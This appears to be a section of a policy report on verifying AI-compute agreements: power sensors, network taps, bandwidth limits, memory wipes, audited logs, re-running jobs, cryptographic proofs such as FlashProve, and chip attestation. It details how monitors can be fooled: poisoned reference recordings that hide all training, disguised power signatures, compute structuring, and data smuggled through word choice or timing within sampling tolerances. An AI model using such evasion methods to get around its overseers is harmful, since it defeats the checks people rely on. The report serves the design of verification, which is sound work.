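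The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours behind that false-alarm rate, including when the one alarm occurred. A verifier monitoring a busy chatbot would most need to know the rate while the chip generates text, but the test measured that rate less precisely than the idle rate because the chip generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, at 95 percent confidence.

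An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The monitor also flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates and so left the model unchanged. At the imaginary datacenter described earlier, inspectors would have to record the weather simulations as well as the chatbot, or the simulations would set off alarms all day.

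### How a bad reference recording hides training

The recordings of permitted work, known as the reference, have to come from the operator's own chips, and the operator controls what those chips run. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong and found that some errors are easy to notice, while others produce no sign.

A verifier would soon notice if the reference recordings left out a permitted workload entirely. When the reference contained text generation but no idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

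The silent failures arise because the reference recordings have two uses. Some teach the model what is normal, and others set the threshold, which is the level that only 5 percent of the recordings exceed. If the second group contains work that the first does not, that work gets high scores and raises the threshold, so hidden training falls below it. When Kimpson put idling in the second group but not the first, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by secretly training while the verifier recorded. If that training is in the first group, the model instead learns to treat it as normal. In either case the monitor raises no alarms, just as it would at an honest site.

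As a precaution, a verifier can run some known training and check whether the monitor flags it. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training, so this check would have revealed the failure. But when training made up about 5 percent of the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training while missing the best-disguised run completely. The test samples therefore have to resemble the disguises the verifier fears, which brings back some of the guesswork the method was meant to avoid.

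Inspectors would also need to supervise the recording and spread it over several days. References recorded during about four minutes of text generation on one day wrongly flagged an average of 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. Kimpson did not test how much recording a commercial operator would need, given that it might serve dozens of models and update them often.

### From one chip to 100,000

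One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but if 100,000 chips each had such a sensor, and the alarms were independent, the site would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. To reduce the total to ten a day, each sensor would have to average about 27 years between false alarms.

The verifier could instead pool the signals, because a large hidden job would run on many chips at once. The hypothetical job described earlier used 5,000. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 sensors would be in alarm by chance at any moment. A verifier who ignored anything below 200 simultaneous alarms would almost never respond to chance alone, and would still notice 5,000. Even at the upper limit of 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip, about 1,750 sensors would be in alarm by chance at any moment.

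Real false alarms, however, would not be independent, because a software update, a hot afternoon or a rush of unusual requests could affect thousands of chips together. If the operator introduced a new version of the chatbot before anyone had recorded it, all 60,000 chips serving it could go into alarm at once. Pooling would have to cut random alarms by a factor of about 27,000, which the arithmetic suggests is feasible, and also distinguish an innocent shared cause from a prohibited job. Nobody has tested whether it can make that distinction. Such a test would require recordings from many chips side by side in a working datacenter.

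A single meter on the site's power supply would avoid the need for 100,000 sensors. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the hall's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a sonar method that can follow this rhythm as it drifts. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected undisguised training in at least 96 percent of the five-minute stretches that contained it, and gave false alarms in 1 percent of those that did not. At that rate, a site doing no training would have about three false alarms over the 288 stretches in a day.

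The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of the stretches. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, at a much lower false-alarm rate. In small-scale training, reaching the same result with the disguise took from nearly two to nearly four times as much compute.

All the power readings came from a simulation, though, and the main training run accounted for 90 percent of the simulated AI load. The other 10 percent came from smaller training jobs, which were present in the cases with and without a violation. A hidden job on 5 percent of the site's chips would be no bigger than this background. If the result carries over to real sites, it is good evidence that a meter could detect a datacenter switching from inference to training, but it provides little evidence about smaller diversions. Meters on individual racks or rows might detect those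 and would be sensible to test next.

Power readings are less useful for estimating how much computing a site has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and found that the energy used per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work larger than the chip's rated capacity for the declared work. That bound is deliberately cautious, but they constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41 percent of that capacity. The bound fell to about 6 percent when the verifier could re-run the declared work and apply other restrictions, with most of the improvement coming from the re-running. That would be almost precise enough to detect the 5 percent job at the imaginary site.

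### Taps on the cables

A network tap records what the machines send and receive. On an optical fibre, a splitter can divert a little of the light into a second fibre while the rest continues to its destination. The tap can compute a hash of the data instead of keeping the data itself. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes and that cannot practically be turned back into the data. The verifier stores the hash with the time, and the operator stores the data. Later the verifier picks some entries and demands the data behind them. If the operator has altered or deleted any of it, the hashes will not match.

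The verifier has to analyse the selected data separately from the tap to determine whether the traffic came from a permitted job, for example by re-running the computation that was supposed to have produced the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire between a cluster and the outside world, with the aim of making it infeasible for an operator to get the results of an undisclosed job out unrecorded. This traffic is fairly light, because it is mainly prompts, answers and instructions from staff, and it passes through a small number of fibres. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the datacenter. The imaginary site's 100,000 chips cost about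 $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, and 0.01 percent of that is about $310,000.

Traffic inside the datacenter is far larger, because chips working on one model constantly exchange intermediate results. Cankaya estimates that optical taps on these links would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the site's cost, or $6 million to $47 million on the same basis. That would probably pay for checking a random sample of the traffic, but not for recording all of it. The whole range is below the note's affordability target of 5 percent, and part of it is below the ideal of 1 percent.

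The extra money would pay for taps on the links to storage and the links between racks. The storage taps could show which datasets and model weights the chips loaded. The rack taps could show whether racks were working on a job together, so a secret training run that spread across the hall would risk leaving a record. With taps only at the boundary, an operator could train a model in secret and leave it on the site's disks until someone disconnected the taps.

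Taps between racks would miss traffic that stays inside a rack, where most connections are short copper cables. Copper can't be split like fibre, so a device has to read the signal and send it on again, which adds a delay of about 60 billionths of a second at each hop with current equipment. The alternative is to modify the switches that route the traffic, which only their manufacturer can do. Cankaya expects either method to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

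Some information can also pass a tap unnoticed, hidden in the timing of messages or in their addressing data. An active tap, which receives and rewrites the traffic, can remove most of these hiding places, but the operator will then want proof that the device is not leaking secrets to the verifier.

The main argument for taps is that the parts already exist. Optical splitters are sold in large numbers, and stock exchanges, including Germany's, already use taps built on reprogrammable chips. Cankaya reports that such hardware can handle 800 gigabits a second or more. It is still uncertain whether the light will be strong enough after splitting, whether factories can make enough secure taps, and whether the complete system can withstand an operator trying to defeat it. The note recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that only does inference.

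### Slower links between racks

Training one large model on many racks depends on very fast connections between them, while a chatbot mostly receives and sends text. A verifier could use this difference by having the operator disconnect the fast network and limiting the speed of the ordinary one. Unlike most checks in this field, the disconnection can be confirmed by looking at the cabling. The method would suit only halls that the operator had declared for inference, because the 30,000 chips doing lawful training at the imaginary site would need to keep their fast links.

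The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests limiting each rack to about 100 KB of data a second. It estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a month. At 100 H100-equivalents to a rack, each rack would handle about 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB, a second. This figure is probably too low for a rack used only for inference, because Google also uses its chips for training. Images and video need far more data than text, so operators would push for a looser limit.

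Suppose the limit were 10 MB a second. In ordinary training, each rack sends out its change to every weight after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, this update is 10¹² bytes. Sending it at 10⁷ bytes a second takes 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. A training run needs thousands of updates, so it would take years.

Developers can reduce communication between racks, however, by having each rack train its own copy of the model for a while and then send only the most important changes, in compressed form. The developers of Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, exchanged updates once every 30 steps and made each one 146 times smaller than a full update at four bytes per parameter. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 27 GB per update instead of 4 TB.

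| Limit per rack | Full update, one byte per parameter | Update compressed as in Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB a second (fast links) | 2.5 seconds | less than 0.1 seconds |
| 100 MB a second | 2.8 hours | 4.6 minutes |
| 10 MB a second | 28 hours | 46 minutes |
| 100 KB a second | 116 days | 3.2 days |

If each step takes ten seconds, 30 steps take five minutes. At 10 MB a second, the rack would then need 46 minutes to send its update, so every five minutes of training would take about 51 minutes in total. This reduces the slowdown to roughly tenfold. At 100 KB a second, it would be about 900-fold, so the slowdown depends heavily on how tight a limit operators would accept.

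The tenfold figure is a weak extrapolation. Covenant-72B was far smaller than a frontier model, and its developers combined updates from about 20 copies, whereas the imaginary site would have 1,000 racks. Merging updates from so many copies might make training less effective. Nobody has compared the model with an identical one trained over fast links, so it isn't clear how much the compression reduced its quality. The ten-second step is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the time each rack would need to receive the others' updates. These points suggest a larger slowdown. Better compression would reduce the slowdown, and researchers have commercial reasons to keep improving compression.

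Link limits also don't restrict what each rack can compute on its own. A rack equivalent to 100 H100s, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would reach 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft agreement, in about three days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than nine months.

Limits on communication may be even less effective against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the scores. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are a form of inference and need little communication. For this reason, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the existing prototypes for restricting sites to inference would probably be ineffective, and that stricter measures would also be needed, such as wiping the machines' memory every few minutes.

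### Wiping memory and proving it

A secret training job has to keep its partly trained model somewhere between steps. If the operator regularly erased all the memory and reloaded only the approved model, the job would lose its progress. The verifier can't rely on the operator's report that the memory is empty, so it asks for proof.

The proof works by filling the memory with numbers that only the verifier can predict. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. An operator hiding a model would not have room to store all the numbers, and enough requests would reveal that some were missing. The operator must fill all the memory at the same time, because otherwise they could move the hidden model from one device to another before the first was wiped.

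To avoid sending huge amounts of data, the verifier can send a short starting value from which the machine calculates the rest. This makes it possible to cheat by calculating numbers on request instead of storing them. The method prevents this by making each number depend on a long chain of earlier ones and requiring each answer within about a millisecond, which is too short to recalculate the chain.

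*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical tests of these protocols, on small internet-connected devices. It found them feasible, though they could take several seconds on slow devices. An AI server has far more memory, including disks as well as the fast memory next to the chips.

*Memory Wipes*, a report by the engineering company Amodo Design, describes an attempt to scale up memory erasure. The company first erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and all of an attached disk. It then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could calculate the numbers used to fill the memory. At first the method would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 GB, because the server had to calculate about 2,000 numbers for each one it kept. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks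 cut the time sharply. Amodo Design estimates that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks.

The estimate for wiping the disks in a GB200 system is about 24 hours. The company tested one 1 TB drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 MB a second. The speed dropped sharply after the first 12 GB or so and averaged about 4 percent of the advertised rate over the whole drive, so filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 system may have 15 TB of disk, which would take 15 times as long. Nobody has yet wiped a GB200, and the estimate could fall a good deal if its drives are faster or can be written in parallel.

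Discussions of the test have also put the memory left unwiped at over 100 TB per rack. That figure fits a wipe that leaves out the disks, since a GB200 rack normally has 18 compute trays, which at 15 TB each would hold 270 TB on disk. It is too high for a complete wipe, because Amodo Design expects that a stripped-down operating system could leave less than about 1 GB that cannot be erased. For now, an inspectorate would therefore have to choose between a wipe that takes a day and one that leaves ample room for a hidden model.

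A memory wipe must be almost complete to prevent a model from being kept. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB of fast memory each, or 19,200 GB in all. A compressed model of 1 GB would take up about 0.005 percent of that memory, so a wipe would have to cover more than 99.99 percent to leave no room for it. Even Amodo Design's target would leave about enough space for that one model.

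How often to wipe the machines depends on the other limits in force. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3 percent of the machines' time. Over a link limited to 10 MB a second, a full update takes 28 hours to send, so a daily wipe would interrupt it, but a compressed update would get through in 46 minutes. The approved model must also be reloaded after each wipe. Reloading a 1 TB model over the restricted link would take 28 hours, so the site would need a separate fast connection that could carry only approved models.

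Amodo Design plans to study writing to all the disks in parallel, using the AI chips to calculate the numbers to write, and wiping only part of a system at a time. A more promising idea is to move the disks out of the racks, so that the verifier could monitor storage separately and wipe the rest in under an hour. This would be easier in a new datacenter than in an existing one. The verifier would also have to deal with the small memories in network switches and other equipment.

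### What could be installed within a year

Disconnecting the fast links is the measure closest to being ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that governments could do this securely with a year's preparation, and could also install devices that enforce a speed limit, but that memory wipes might prove impractical. When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that performed well enough to slow training substantially. A later, more hopeful note predicted prototypes of some measures within a few months, though not specifically of wiping.

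Clip-on current sensors and power meters are also simple to add to an existing site and require no changes by the chip's manufacturer. Ensuring that their readings can be trusted is difficult. An inspectorate would have to protect thousands of sensors from tampering, supervise the reference recordings and decide in advance what to do if a sensor's signal stopped. The published tests include no cost estimates for this work. A meter at the site's power input would need far less protection, which is a good reason to try it on a real datacenter first.

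None of these devices has faced a determined opponent at full scale. The disguises in Kimpson's experiment were fixed in advance, but a state could study the detector and keep adjusting its disguises. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which some participants will build a verification system and others will try to break it. The company cites a review by Amodo Design that ranks such adversarial testing among the field's least developed parts.

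## Checking records and computations: logs, re-running and cryptographic proof

When a power sensor or a network tap picks up a suspicious signal, the verifier still has to find out which program produced it. The operator's records should show this, but the verifier has to check them without trusting whoever wrote them. Ordinary auditing needs no new technology. Re-running the computations or proving them cryptographically could give stronger evidence, but researchers have so far tried these methods only on prototypes.

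### Logs of chip-hours

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Dean and Larsen (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, describes how a company could report what share of its compute goes to each purpose. The company would keep a database that accounts for all its chip-hours. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry would also include the code and datasets, with links to the AI agent that launched the job and to any further jobs it launched. For a customer's request, the entry would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the conversation. It would also include a transcript, unless the company had promised the customer not to store one.

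Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Capabilities work would include training stronger models, testing new algorithms, preparing data, and any safety research that also made models more capable. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent goes to serving customers, and 7 percent is idle.

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The report would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects labelled as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires of frontier developers, and later move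 it to financial filings.

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor would have to confirm both that the visible compute follows the claimed split and that the company is using no other compute. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company could move research to rented chips that the log doesn't cover. Staff could also label more and more capabilities research as safety work without anyone deciding to deceive the auditor.

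Dean and Larsen argue that companies and auditors could use additional auditing measures to limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure to cheat. This is an estimate, since no company has tried the system yet. Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean (2026) discussed capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute when they reposted *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on their organisation's blog, but said they were not very confident in any given detail. If the error were 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent might be using 21 percent, still far below 64 percent.

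The same error would be too large for checking a limit on training runs. At the imaginary datacenter with 100,000 H100s, it would amount to 6,000 chips, which could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about five days.

A company's auditor would also do little to reassure a foreign government. That government would want to choose which records to examine, and to know that nobody had rewritten them after it chose.

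### Commitment and challenge

Hashes like those from a network tap can prevent an operator from rewriting its records. The verifier receives a hash of each job's inputs and outputs, which commits the operator to one version of the job.

The verifier later challenges the operator over a random selection of jobs. A server reruns each job with the declared program and recorded input, then compares the result with the recorded output. The operator has to treat every job as one that the verifier might pick.

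The arithmetic is the same as for the random check of servers. If a fraction f of the jobs are false, meaning that the declared program would not give the recorded output, n independent random samples will catch at least one false job with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 0.1 percent of jobs are false, 3,000 samples give about a 95 percent chance of catching one. That chance is almost the same whether the site ran ten million jobs or ten billion.

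The formula also shows the limits of Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects. If a tenth of the non-capabilities compute carried a false label, 30 draws weighted by compute would have a 96 percent chance of including some of it. If the share were one hundredth, the chance would fall to 26 percent. In either case, the auditor would still have to recognise the false label.

If the verifier picked jobs with equal probability, it would be very unlikely to find a months-long training run that the operator had logged as a single entry among billions of chat requests. It could instead pick jobs with probability proportional to their chip-hours. A hidden run that used 5 percent of all chip-hours would then have a 95 percent chance of being picked within 59 draws. Re-running a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the operator would have to record it in pieces that the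 verifier could re-run separately.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets customers check the work of a company they pay to adapt or run a model. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers, records the values passing between blocks, and gives the customer hashes of those values. The customer can later choose a block and a range of training steps, and secure hardware recomputes only that part. Under a treaty, inspectors could use the same method to check a long training run by recomputing a small sample of its steps.

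Re-running also measures how much compute a job needs. An operator who claimed that a chatbot needed 60,000 chips when it needed 55,000 could use the other 5,000 for something else, but re-running the jobs could reveal the exaggeration. This is partly why, in the study by Kimpson and colleagues, re-running greatly reduced the hidden work that power readings could miss.

Random sampling works best against a state that wants to stay in the agreement and cheat in secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design for this case, drawing on a 2010 paper by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, while an open attacker can try as often as it likes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by what the state would lose if caught, exceeds the expected gain. A state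 that no longer minds getting caught can refuse the challenge.

Honest operators would also fail some checks, because a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory could cause a hash mismatch. If one honest job in 100,000 failed this way, a verifier who re-ran 3,000 jobs a day would see about 11 such failures a year at one site. The system overview therefore proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a procedure for disclosing progressively more information until a failure can be attributed to either technical error or malice. It leaves the details open and includes a request for ideas from readers. Negotiating the procedure may be as hard as building the technology.

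### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Re-running is conclusive only if repeating the computation faithfully produces the same output, which ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

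During inference, this order can depend on how many other customers' requests the chip is processing at once. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that none of the inference software it measured gave identical bits in all conditions. Results from PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, varied with the number of requests processed together on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The differences are usually tiny, but one can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

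If a verifier accepts such differences, an operator who cheats could pass off deliberate changes as normal variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that an operator could use the differences to hide messages in the choice of words. A network tap would record every word but would not reveal the hidden message.

The most direct remedy is software that always does the additions in the same order. DeepSeek, which uses such software in its training runs, reports very little loss of speed, and the American company Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5 percent. These are the developers' own figures. At the imaginary datacenter, a 5 percent loss would be like losing 5,000 chips, worth about $155 million at 2025 prices. That is more than three times the highest estimate of the cost of putting taps on the site's internal cables.

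Operators could avoid some of this loss by recording how the chips grouped the work, so that the verifier can reproduce the same order later. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* argues that exact checking is possible without slowing inference. Verifiers could instead accept approximate matches but examine more than the final words. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another party with the model can check using a fraction of the original computation. This should work well against a provider who substitutes a cheaper model to save money. A state trying to smuggle out small amounts of data would be harder to catch, because it could try to keep its changes within the tolerance.

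Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's adversarial testbed uses racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. Its government-funded team of attackers has the final say over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. A one-rack pilot could measure the cost of re-running ordinary customer traffic, and that measurement would be more useful than the developers' estimates.

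### Telling training from inference

A job that re-runs correctly shows that the operator declared the right program, but not that the agreement permits it, because a training run can be as repeatable as running a chatbot. In their proposal for network taps, Cankaya and colleagues leave aside the question of whether the declared program is permitted.

If the verifier could read the code, it could look for the step that changes the model's weights. But an operator could write the code so that this step was hard to recognise, or use a training method that the verifier had never seen. Computer scientists proved in the 1950s that no procedure can classify every program correctly. The parties could instead agree on a list of approved models and inference programs and treat anything else as a violation. This would be much easier to check, but operators update their software often and would need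 approval each time.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require the verifier to read the program. The operator first commits to a frozen package containing the model's weights and the inference code. From then on, every output must be reproducible from that package and one small input. The parties cap the size of each input, the size of each output and the compute used to turn one into the other.

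Ordinary inference fits within tight limits on input size and compute. A million-token prompt is only about 2 MB. Training on a trillion tokens, far fewer than current frontier models use, would require about a million times as much input and far more compute than any chat request.

An operator could try to get around the limits by dividing training into steps, each as small as a chat request. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, and think cloud providers could probably detect it. Reuter and colleagues' limits would add another obstacle, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and these are not in the frozen package. The operator would have to supply them as input, along with the other values the training method keeps. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, this input could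 total 10 to 20 TB, five to ten million times the size of the million-token prompt.

The limits also make sampling more effective, because a large violation has to consist of many false jobs. If each job could use at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, for example, a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need at least a million false jobs. Among ten billion honest jobs, those million would make up about 0.01 percent of the total, and checking about 30,000 randomly chosen jobs would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

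An operator might still get around the limits by training only a small add-on to the model, which would need far less than 10 TB between steps. It could also use permitted inference to produce training data for a model at a secret site, and every job at the declared site would then pass because none would be training. Even so, a training step involves so much more data than a chat request that an evader would have to shrink the data by a factor of thousands or more. That gap seems a more promising basis for a rule than trying to recognise training code, though nobody has yet tested the limits against an operator with time to look for ways around them.

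### Whose server repeats the jobs

If the verifier builds the machine used to re-run computations, it can be sure which program runs on it and can examine the code and weights directly. However, the operator would be loading its most valuable files onto a rival's hardware.

A server of this kind can be small. If it had 1 percent of the datacenter's computing power but were a tenth as efficient, because it has to run code written for different chips, it could repeat one job in 1,000. The operator could then expect to run about 1,000 false jobs before the first detection, which allows very little training if each job is small. The difference in chips may be a bigger problem than the cost, since *Signed but Steerable* found that some results also changed from one chip architecture to another.

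If the operator supplies the server, its files stay on hardware it trusts. The verifier would see only hashes of the server's inputs and outputs, and would check them against the hashes recorded earlier. This works with Reuter and colleagues' limits, which concern only the sizes of inputs and outputs and the amount of compute. The verifier would still have to control the server's cables and storage. Otherwise the operator could store the expected outputs beforehand and return them without repeating the computation.

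A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust either server. The operator produces a proof that the program it committed to turned the recorded input into the recorded output. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer without seeing the model's weights.

| Method | What the verifier can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Server built by the verifier | The program itself, including code and weights | The operator's files pass through a rival's hardware |
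| Server supplied by the operator | Matching outputs, and limits on each job's size and compute | The verifier cannot read the code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Any property the parties have written into the proof | High computing cost, and a need for exact arithmetic |

The system overview proposes starting with an isolated room where both sides' processors evaluate the evidence and release only an answer in an agreed form. It proposes switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature enough to be the better choice.

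### FlashProve and the cost of proof

To prove an inference, the software rewrites the model as a long list of equations. Each equation relates a few numbers, such as two inputs and their product. The operator commits to all the numbers, and random challenges then test combinations of the equations. A false number anywhere will almost certainly make a test fail. The proof also mixes in random values so that the answers to the challenges reveal nothing about the weights.

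Floating-point rounding is hard to handle in a cryptographic proof. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that a proof needs a function with one exact result for each input, so developers replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Proof systems also use arithmetic in which numbers return to zero when they reach a fixed limit. If a sum inside the model could reach that limit, a cheat could alter the computation and still satisfy the proof's equations, so the developers must show that no sum can reach it.

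In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve produces cryptographic proofs that keep the model's weights hidden. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development, as well as let customers check which model answered them.

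The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB and took about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Producing the proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with ordinary software, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load. Before the first proof, the operator spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

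FlashProve does not prove the computation that a commercial server normally runs. The tested version of Llama 4 Maverick uses whole numbers and weights compressed to 4 bits. Solberg reports that its preferred next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. A long reply will almost certainly contain such a difference. If differences were independent and occurred at 6.8 percent of positions, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position.

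An operator using FlashProve would therefore have to serve the whole-number model to its customers or accept FlashProve's looser check, which allows some departures from the preferred token but gives weaker evidence of how the operator produced the text. In the main benchmark, each proof confirmed only one token per request. Checking every token made no measurable difference to speed, but Solberg notes that this option uses the looser check and that a reply cut short would still pass as a complete one.

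Solberg's Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices between words. It handled 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Sable does not fully hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs could reveal those of a closed model, so the present version suits only models that anyone can download. Its whole-number version of the model also disagreed with the original about the next token at nearly 14 percent of positions, though whole-number versions of Qwen3 models scored within two points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

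In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to have removed the mismatch, the most awkward problem with FlashProve, using a proof system for ordinary floating-point serving that also hides the weights. But Song is an independent researcher working alone, the paper appeared only in November, and other teams have not yet confirmed the results.

With random challenges, the operator has to prove only the replies the verifier picks. Proving every reply would be impractical at an overhead of 94 times. FlashProve processed about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so one chip could produce 3,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours. The verifier could check them all in about 14 hours on one 24-thread computer. If proofs for a frontier model and longer conversations took 100 times as much computation, the daily sample would still occupy only about 32 of the site's 100,000 chips. An overhead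 of a million times could be tolerable if the verifier needed proof of only one token in a billion.

Sampling leaves room for a small amount of cheating, and how much that matters depends on where the taps are. Suppose the site answers 300 million requests a day and the verifier picks 3,000. An operator could falsify about 100,000 requests before expecting to be caught once. If each reply had 1,024 tokens and each token carried two bytes of hidden data, the operator could smuggle out about 200 MB. If the taps were instead between racks, the recorded outputs would include the model's working memory, perhaps 30 KB per token. The same number of false requests could carry about 3 TB, enough to move a large model. The verifier would therefore need more samples, or tighter limits on output, for traffic inside the hall.

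Mistakes in the proof software are another danger. If a developer leaves out an equation, the software may accept a false computation without warning, and developers of other proof systems have made this mistake. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that its protocol is sound. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all agree. Ticong adds that the project's page describes it as an unmaintained research artifact.

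FlashProve would help with one of Baker and colleagues' four checks by showing that a chatbot's answers came from the declared model. It cannot show what the chip did the rest of the time. The verifier would also need to get the model's cryptographic commitment from a trusted source, because a proof about an unapproved model could also be valid. Existing proof systems cover inference and small adjustments to a model. For frontier training runs, re-running selected steps is much closer to practical use than cryptographic proof.

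### Attestation by the chips

Some chips can already report which software they run. When a protected session begins, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. A verifier who knows the hash of the approved software can compare the two. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as evidence that nobody has tampered with the code on an AI chip. This method adds very little computation compared with a cryptographic proof, and the chip can run ordinary floating-point software.

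In its summary of a report on international verification, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this technology can already support checks on less sensitive computations at a limited scale, including on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips. It expects that a scalable system for highly sensitive work may take a few years of intense effort.

Analysts disagree mainly about which tasks the technology suits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that the protected mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips, so it was better suited to bounded checks on one chip than to frontier training. *Beyond Training* (2026) judged that a regulator could require attestation for inference within two to three years. Cloud companies already sell protected machines, but as of September, Google's and Amazon's services for running AI models did not offer customers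 attestation evidence. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced research on using protected machines to secure the company's model weights and users' data.

Trusting a chip's signature means trusting the company that made the chip and the security of the key inside it. China might suspect that an American manufacturer had kept copies of the keys for the US government, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Recent physical attacks on secure hardware imply that a prover who owns the building and can open the machines in private may be able to extract the keys or forge the reports. Guards and cameras could make this harder, but the verifier would then depend on physical inspection to trust the electronic evidence.

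The system overview accepts this, and none of its treaty checks depends on signing keys or seals alone. Different processors from separate supply chains would compute the same hashes and compare them, while inspectors watched who touched the equipment. Attestation could still be useful between a company and its own government, where neither side expects the other to take chips apart. Between rivals, its safest use would be to choose which jobs to re-run.

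## What verification reveals: secrecy, privacy and security

Checks that show the verifier evidence of compliance can also reveal information the prover wants to keep secret. An inspector who counts chips learns how much computing power a site has, and a network tap that detects hidden training may also capture customers' conversations. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. Nobody has measured how much information a monitored datacenter would leak, so the evidence comes from formal theory, earlier arms control and arithmetic.

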